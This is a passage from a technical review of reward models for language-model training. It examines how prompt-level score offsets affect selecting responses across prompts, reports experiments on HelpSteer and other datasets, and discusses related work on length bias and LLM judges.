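Modrzejewski and Radzikowski test comparisons across prompts directly. Take a pool of $N$ responses to many prompts, where people have given response $i$ the rating $u_i$. A reward model that doesn't see these ratings scores the pool, and the $K$ responses with the highest scores form the selected set $S$. The selected quality is their average rating,

$$U = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in S} u_i.$$

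In the main tests, $K$ is 30 percent of $N$. Selecting at random would give the pool's average rating, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives an upper limit. The researchers also report pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the higher-rated of two responses to the same prompt.

Selected quality can vary widely while pair accuracy stays the same. Suppose two responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 3, two responses to another have ratings of 1 and 0, and we keep the two responses with the highest model scores. If the scores equal the ratings, we keep both responses to the first prompt, and selected quality is 3.5. If we add 3 to the scores for the second prompt, we keep the better response to each prompt, and selected quality falls to 2.5. If we add 5 instead, we keep both responses to the second prompt, and selected quality falls to 0.5. Pair accuracy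 is 100 percent in all three cases.

### Correct, permuted and omitted means

The training experiment uses the split of squared error described earlier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the within-prompt part, $L_W$, and changed the part that pulls a prompt's mean score $\bar r$ towards its mean rating $\bar h$.

| Condition | Loss for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Correct mean | $L_W + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$ |
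| Permuted mean | $L_W + (\bar r - \bar h')^2$, where $\bar h'$ is another prompt's mean rating |
| Omitted mean | $L_W$ |

Suppose the four responses to one prompt have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the four responses to another have ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 0. In every condition, the model is trained to score the best response to each prompt 2 points above the worst. With correct means, it is also trained to give the two prompts average scores of 3 and 1. If the permutation swaps these means, the target averages are 1 and 3 instead. With omitted means, the loss does not depend on the two averages.

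The permuted condition tests whether the mean term helps training only by keeping scores in the range of the ratings, which a target from the wrong prompt could also do. If so, correct and permuted means would work equally well.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four rated responses. They trained five models of each size in each condition, using different random seeds. All conditions used the same starting models, data order and number of updates. The test used another 1,123 prompts, with 4,492 responses rated from 0 to 4.

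| Model and condition | Selected quality | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct mean | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B, permuted mean | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B, omitted mean | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B, correct mean | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B, permuted mean | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B, omitted mean | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7B, correct means raised selected quality by 0.118 points over omitted means (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160) and by 0.111 points over permuted means (0.062 to 0.157). At 0.6B, the gains were 0.095 points over omitted means (0.050 to 0.139) and 0.122 points over permuted means (0.067 to 0.180). These intervals account for the choice of prompts and seeds and are widened to allow for two comparisons at each size. The gain was positive for every seed.

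Random selection would have given a quality of 2.850, and the upper limit was 3.808. At 1.7B, filtering with the omitted-mean model improved on random selection by 0.376 points, and filtering with the correct-mean model improved on it by 0.495 points, about a third more.

The omitted-mean models had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on same-prompt comparisons would therefore choose one that is worse at filtering a dataset.

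The test prompts did not appear in training, so the models had learned something from the ratings that they could apply to new text. A tabular model could not have done this. But training and testing used the same kind of ratings, so if raters were more generous on some kinds of prompt, a model that learned this habit would also score higher on the test.

Better offsets may also not be the only reason for the gain. The researchers subtracted from each score the model's average score for separately generated responses to the same prompt, which cancels any offset. At 1.7B, on a separate set of HelpSteer prompts, the correct-mean models still selected better responses than both controls with every seed, so the models must also have differed in how they scored responses relative to others for the same prompt. The correct-mean models may have learned from the mean ratings about faults that all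 four training responses share, which therefore don't affect $L_W$.

### Training on pairs from HelpSteer2

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar experiment on the 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, using both responses' ratings. They added ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which uses the preferences but not the ratings, and tested the models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. They averaged the results over five seeds.

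| Training | Selected quality, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Selected quality, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean | 3.222 | 68.1% | 3.195 |
| Permuted mean | 3.144 | 66.4% | 3.010 |
| Omitted mean | 3.162 | 65.0% | 3.107 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% | 2.989 |

At 1.7B parameters, training with the correct means scored 0.078 points higher than training with permuted means (interval 0.039 to 0.136), 0.060 higher than training without the means (0.028 to 0.103) and 0.180 higher than Bradley-Terry training (0.124 to 0.244). The intervals include variation from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of seeds.

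The advantage over Bradley-Terry training is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers tuned the two methods separately and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores how far apart the ratings are. About two thirds of the advantage (0.120 of the 0.180 points) is the difference between Bradley-Terry training and the omitted-mean condition, neither of which constrains the offset. This difference may come from the rating gaps, which give different prompts a common scale, or from the training settings. As we saw earlier, such settings can affect an offset that the labels don't constrain.

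The correct-mean and Bradley-Terry models performed almost equally well at picking the best of four responses to one prompt. The difference was 0.016 points, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.055. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would therefore have missed most of the difference between these models.

The comparison with permuted means gives clearer evidence about offsets. The two models ordered 16 percent of same-prompt pairs differently, which is no more than the researchers saw when they retrained a model with the same settings. But replacing the correct means with permuted ones changed 27 to 34 percent of the selected set, depending on the seed. The responses that entered the set had lower average ratings (2.83 to 2.98) than those that left it (3.06 to 3.27).

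A later set of models shows that offsets can be useful even when the loss doesn't constrain them. The researchers retrained the 1.7B control models because they had lost the original weights. The new omitted-mean models had a selected quality of 3.180. Subtracting each prompt's average score for twelve generated responses reduced this to 3.021, and every seed did better before the subtraction than any seed did after it. Noise in the twelve-response average may explain some of the drop. Still, the result suggests that features learned from differences within prompts, together with the pretrained network, had given these models partly correct offsets.

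The same check weakens the case that correct offsets explain the advantage of correct means over omitted means in this setting. With the retrained controls, that advantage was 0.042 points before the subtraction and 0.060 after it. The subtraction cancels the offsets, so they cannot explain the advantage that remains. The correct-mean models also had higher pair accuracy here. The advantage over permuted means fell from 0.103 points to 0.030, with an interval that includes zero, as we would expect if permuted targets had damaged the offsets.

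### How many cross-context labels would be enough

Together, the two sets of experiments show that reward models can learn from cross-prompt preferences, and that information about average quality can improve selection across prompts. They don't show that a few cross-prompt preferences would be enough to improve that selection. Sun and colleagues trained each model on only same-prompt or only cross-prompt labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used dense supervision in the HelpSteer experiment, with 20,956 ratings that gave each of the 5,239 training prompts its own target. Connecting that many prompts with preferences would take at least 5,238 links.

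A direct test would start with a fixed set of same-prompt labels and vary only the number of cross-context labels added to it. The data described in *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) would suit a first version. They cover two tasks, each with 40,000 prompts and ten responses per prompt, and include an embedding and a reward-model score for every response. Training a small network on 10,000 samples and evaluating it takes 28 seconds without a graphics card.

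The experimenter could divide the helpfulness prompts into two topics, such as cooking and programming, and treat the existing scores as true. Adding −2, 0 or 2 to every programming score would create three sets of true scores that agree on every same-prompt comparison. Without cross-topic labels, training with the same seed would therefore produce the same model from all three sets. The experimenter would then add 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 cross-topic labels, each comparing a cooking response with a programming response. Control models would get the same number of extra same-prompt labels, so that the larger dataset could not explain an improvement.

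The main result would be how much the predicted gap between the topics changes on new prompts when the true gap changes by one point. It would be 0 if the model learned nothing about the offset and 1 if it learned the offset completely. This measure works even if the original scores have arbitrary offsets, because it uses only the constant the experimenter added. The experiment should also report selected quality and pair accuracy. With five seeds, all the conditions would take at most 195 training runs, or less than two hours at 28 seconds each.

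If the topics differed by one constant offset, 100 cross-topic labels on evenly matched pairs should measure it with a standard error of about 0.2. A neural network might need more, because 100 labels added to 10,000 make up only 1 percent of the training data, and training could stop before the network fits them. The network might also learn the offset only for prompts that resemble those in the cross-topic labels. To separate these problems, some runs could show the cross-topic labels more often, and others could spread the same number of labels over more prompts.

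In a harder version, each prompt would have its own added constant. The network could learn to predict the constants for new prompts if they depended on something visible in the text, such as the prompt's length. If the experimenter chose them at random, labels on the training prompts would not help with new prompts, however many labels there were. Real offsets are probably partly predictable from the text, and the number of labels a developer needs depends on how predictable the offsets are.

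HelpSteer would allow a more realistic test. An experimenter could start with the omitted-mean loss, add cross-prompt preferences derived from the ratings, and measure how much of the 0.118-point gain they recover. The interval for that gain is almost 0.09 points wide, so a test of the same size might detect a recovery of half the gain but would probably miss a recovery of a tenth. Preferences derived from ratings may differ from the choices people would make when comparing responses directly, so a final version would need new human labels.

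## Tests of released reward models across prompts

A reward model trained only on same-prompt preferences still scores every poem and every program. Its labels don't constrain the offset between poem scores and program scores, so the offset comes from the model's pretrained features and training settings. Tests on human-rated responses suggest that the offsets of released models are usually better than having no information about the prompts, but could still be improved a lot.

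### Are the offsets systematic?

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reward model's average score for a prompt from the prompt alone. This average includes the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, so, as they note, there might in principle be nothing to learn. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and scored them with three reward models trained on the Bradley-Terry objective. They then fitted a linear model to predict the average score from an embedding of the prompt.

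On new prompts, the linear predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in average scores for one reward model, 29 to 45 percent for another and 22 to 44 percent for the third, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Similar prompts therefore tend to get similar average scores. The researchers speculate that this may be because training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a network towards a single scale, and that some responses, such as refusals, may also score low whatever the prompt.

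An offset can be predictable but wrong. If a reward model gave every program 3 points too many, a linear model could easily learn that error. The paper's application doesn't test for such errors either. It sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score after subtracting cost. All the candidates would answer the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels when their scores are compared.

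### Reference centring

Testing the offsets takes human ratings of responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare the selections that a reward model makes with and without its offsets. To remove the offset for a prompt $x$, they generate $m$ reference responses $z_1, \dots, z_m$ separately and subtract their average score:

$$r_{\text{centred}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x,z_j).$$

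Adding $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves the centred scores unchanged. Centring preserves every ranking within a prompt, so it can change pooled selection only by changing how many responses are selected from each prompt.

However, centring removes real differences between prompts as well as arbitrary ones. In the earlier example, with ratings of 4 and 3 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, centring on typical references puts both prompts on the same level. This lowers selected quality from 3.5 to 2.5 if the scores equal the ratings, but raises it from 0.5 to 2.5 if the model wrongly added 5 points to the second prompt's scores. The test therefore shows whether using a model's offsets is better or worse than treating all prompts as equally well answered.

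The main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses, and kept 454 of the 1,512 responses. Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six references per prompt. The table shows the average human rating of the kept responses, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Reward model | Trained on | Raw scores | Centred scores | Change (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
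| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.333 (−0.430 to −0.229) |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.264 (−0.379 to −0.174) |
| Tulu-3-8B | Preferences | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.148 (−0.253 to −0.079) |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.128 (−0.216 to −0.068) |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.150 (−0.225 to −0.073) |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.066 (−0.134 to −0.018) |

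Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would have given 3.73. Centring therefore removed about three quarters of Skywork-V2's improvement over random selection and about two fifths of Tulu-3's.

The three models trained on preferences are the most interesting, because same-prompt preferences alone cannot determine an offset. Tulu-3 may be the clearest case, since its documentation lists neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2 as training data. The raw scores of the two Skywork models selected slightly worse responses than those of the models trained on ratings, and their centred scores did much worse, so the Skywork models' larger losses don't mean that their offsets are the best.

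Centring replaced 23 to 50 percent of the kept responses. The new responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. After centring, fewer of the kept responses came from the prompts with the best-rated responses, and more came from the prompts with the worst-rated ones. Centring lowered the average rating of the kept responses at every retention rate from 10 to 70 percent.

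Noise in the reference averages can't explain much of this, because it accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of their variance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only part of each average, choosing the fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in 11 of 12 cases and 0.1 in the other.

The loss depends on which model writes the references. For URM, it was 0.242 points with six references from Qwen, 0.139 with six from Llama and 0.088 with six from Phi-3.5-mini. For DPA, the loss from centring on the Phi references was only 0.022 points, with an interval that includes zero. Each set of references removes a different mixture of the arbitrary offset and real differences between prompts, so the loss doesn't measure the quality of a model's offsets on a fixed scale.

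### Summaries, instructions and judges

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on two other kinds of data. RoSE contains eight systems' summaries of 500 news articles, and the outcome is the share of key facts that a summary includes. Centring lowered this share for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052, and the intervals for four of those five were entirely below zero. For ArmoRM, the share rose by 0.003, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015.

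The other dataset, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Centring lowered the share of kept responses that followed their instructions by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and every interval was below zero. For half of the prompts, either all six responses passed the check or all six failed. Rankings within those prompts don't affect the result, so offsets matter a great deal on this dataset.

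Two proprietary language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse on HelpSteer after centring. The researchers asked each model to rate every response ten times, and averaged the ratings. Centring lowered the average human rating of the kept responses by 0.098 for Sonnet (from 3.23) and by 0.215 for Haiku (from 3.26).

WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' satisfaction, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, and centring its rewards lowered that average by 0.165. Its training labels constrain the offset, but it selected no better than the models trained on preferences. This is weak evidence against such labels, because WildReward differs from the other models in both its data and its objective. Users' satisfaction in conversation may also differ from the helpfulness that HelpSteer's raters judged. The matched training experiments in the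 previous section are a better test of whether constraining the offset helps.

### How much better could the offsets be?

To see how much better offsets could help, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each model's rankings within prompts and used the human ratings to find the best number of responses to take from each prompt. This allocation would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points over selecting by raw score. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Since offsets can produce almost any such allocation, better ones could in principle recover most of the shortfall.

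Much of that gain may be unachievable in practice. The ideal allocation uses the same ratings that measure its success, and only one person rated each HelpSteer response, so it benefits from ratings that happened to be generous. It can also avoid prompts whose responses the model ranks badly, which makes ranking errors look less harmful than they would be in best-of-n.

A simple correction didn't find any of the missing quality. The researchers fitted the formula

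$$\text{predicted rating} = a + b_1(r - m) + b_2 m$$

on half of the prompts, where $m$ is the average score of a prompt's references. If the raw scores gave too much or too little weight to differences between prompts, changing $b_2$ relative to $b_1$ should have helped. On the other half of the prompts, the average rating changed by between −0.011 and 0.018 points, which is no clear improvement.

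The same exercise provides further evidence that the offsets are informative. When the predictions used only prompt-level information, the kept sets had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork models, this was better than using only the centred scores, which reflect the model's preferences among responses to the same prompt.

It is less clear whether better selection produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on data selected by raw scores and, separately, by centred scores. The two selections shared only 30 percent of their responses. Each trained model won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the original, and the test detected no difference between them. However, the two judges often changed their answers when the order of the responses changed, so this result does not show that the selections were equally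 useful.

### Variation between prompts

In HelpSteer, 45 to 65 percent of the variance in the scores of 18 released models is between prompts, compared with 26 percent for the human ratings. Part of this gap comes from noise in individual human ratings, which adds to the variation within prompts. Correcting for the noise raises the human share to between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable we assume the raters to be, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerate differences between prompts.

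Noise can't explain the difference in HelpSteer2, where 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six main models' scores is between prompts, compared with close to zero for human ratings. These models assign different levels to different prompts even though the ratings don't support this.

We can test whether the levels are informative by splitting each prompt's responses into two halves and correlating a model's average score on one half with the average human rating or vote on the other. In HelpSteer, this correlation is 0.22 to 0.31, depending on the model, compared with 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. In HelpSteer2, it is close to zero for the models. On the Reddit posts, it is between 0.00 and 0.09, although the votes on the two halves have a correlation of 0.54. The levels therefore contain information about HelpSteer ratings but very little about Reddit votes.

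Removing the offsets also has mixed effects in HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the score of the other response to the same prompt from each response's score. This slightly raised the correlation between scores and ratings for all three models trained on preferences, for example from 0.40 to 0.43 for Skywork-V2, but the average rating of the top 30 percent fell by 0.01 to 0.18 points.

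Applying the same increasing function to every score can change the share of variance that lies between prompts without changing which responses pooled selection keeps. A high share is therefore not a fault in itself, and developers can't use the share to choose the best model for filtering data.

### Features of the response and features of the match

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, suggest one way in which same-prompt training could produce useful offsets. They divide the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both:

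$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{free}}(y) + r_{\text{related}}(x,y).$$

The prompt-free part is not an offset, because it can differ between responses to the same prompt. For two responses, let $\Delta(x)$ be the score gap when both are paired with prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

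The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two responses. If two prompts are equally likely and the gaps are 3 and 1, the prompt-free gap is 2. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 1 and −1, so without knowing the prompt we would have no reason to prefer either response. The left side of the equation always falls as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so we can find the solution by binary search.

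Mao and colleagues tested a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing each pair's prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred near their original values, so the model's preferences depended largely on the responses themselves.

A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as one for fewer factual errors, can carry over to other prompts in the way the span criterion describes. A bias can carry over in the same way. If a model learns to reward length, it may score essays above limericks because essays are longer.

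Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer prompt with the same general instruction and scored the responses again. The scores still varied by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. But the correlation between average scores and average human ratings, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the offsets that tracks human ratings therefore seems to depend on how well responses answer their prompts, not just on features of the responses themselves. This conclusion is tentative, because the unusual input may also have made the scores less reliable.

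Scores also depend on whether the response matches the prompt. In HelpSteer2, pairing a response with random other prompts lowered its score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations across the six main models. This is consistent with the result for QRM-Llama3-8B, because a wrong prompt can lower two responses' scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. In any single swap, part of the change may come from a difference between the two prompts' offsets.

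Mao and colleagues regard large prompt-free gaps as a sign of bias, and their training method postpones pairs with such gaps. In one experiment, annotators had preferred the longer response in 80 percent of the training pairs, and the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark, from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. With a larger model and ordinary training data, accuracy rose from 72 to 82 percent. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so these results don't measure changes in the offsets. The method might improve the offsets by weakening a preference for length, or make them worse by weakening a general preference for accuracy.

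### When subtracting the offset makes sense

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for removing offsets before training a language model. They worry that a reward model may learn to favour a format, such as an academic paper, because all the responses to some prompts had that format. It might then give a high score to an academic paper even when the user asked for a short brief.

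Their method adds a second output, $C(x)$, which the network computes from the prompt before it reads the response. Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\big(r(x,y^+) - C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y^-) - C(x)\big)^2.$$

Adding the same number to $C(x)$ and both rewards leaves the total loss unchanged, so the penalty doesn't determine the offset. It trains $C(x)$ to predict whatever offset the reward model has. The developer then trains the language model on $r(x,y) - C(x)$.

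In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scores a technology article above an advertisement, and the new model reverses this order. Subtracting $C(x)$ can't cause this reversal, because both responses have the same prompt, so the change must come from training with the penalty. If $C(x)$ equals the average of the two rewards, the penalty is half the square of the gap between them, so it discourages large gaps. Subtracting $C(x)$ can still reduce noise in reinforcement learning, as the baselines discussed earlier do.

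This doesn't conflict with the results on reference centring, which concern pooled selection. A developer could subtract the offset for reinforcement learning on fixed prompts and keep it for filtering data.

An offset can also distort measurements of bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers remove a reward model's reliance on a feature such as length. They point out that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes a common regression-based measure of this reliance, but doesn't change the optimal policy.

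Suppose two poems of 100 and 200 words both score 0, and two essays of 500 and 600 words both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a regression across all four responses gives a gain of about 0.7 points per hundred words. If a developer subtracts this supposed length bias, the shorter response to each prompt will score 0.7 points higher than the longer one. The offset between the prompts had no effect on best-of-n, but the correction adds a preference for short responses. Lamparth and colleagues define an alternative measure that is unaffected by such offsets.

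Evaluating a model with a single correlation across all prompts has the opposite problem, because it can hide poor ranking of responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's ratings with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement over random choice.

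About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and four fifths of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. These figures imply that nearly 90 percent of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average. That agreement can help pooled selection but not best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

GPT-5 also gave equal ratings to the two responses in about two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21 to 61 percent. But direct comparisons can't replace ratings in a system that filters across prompts. A judge can also filter well across prompts even if it often fails to order a pair of responses correctly. Counting ties as errors, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku correctly ordered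 only 48 and 55 percent of the HelpSteer pairs with different human ratings, yet their pooled selections were about as good as those of the dedicated reward models.
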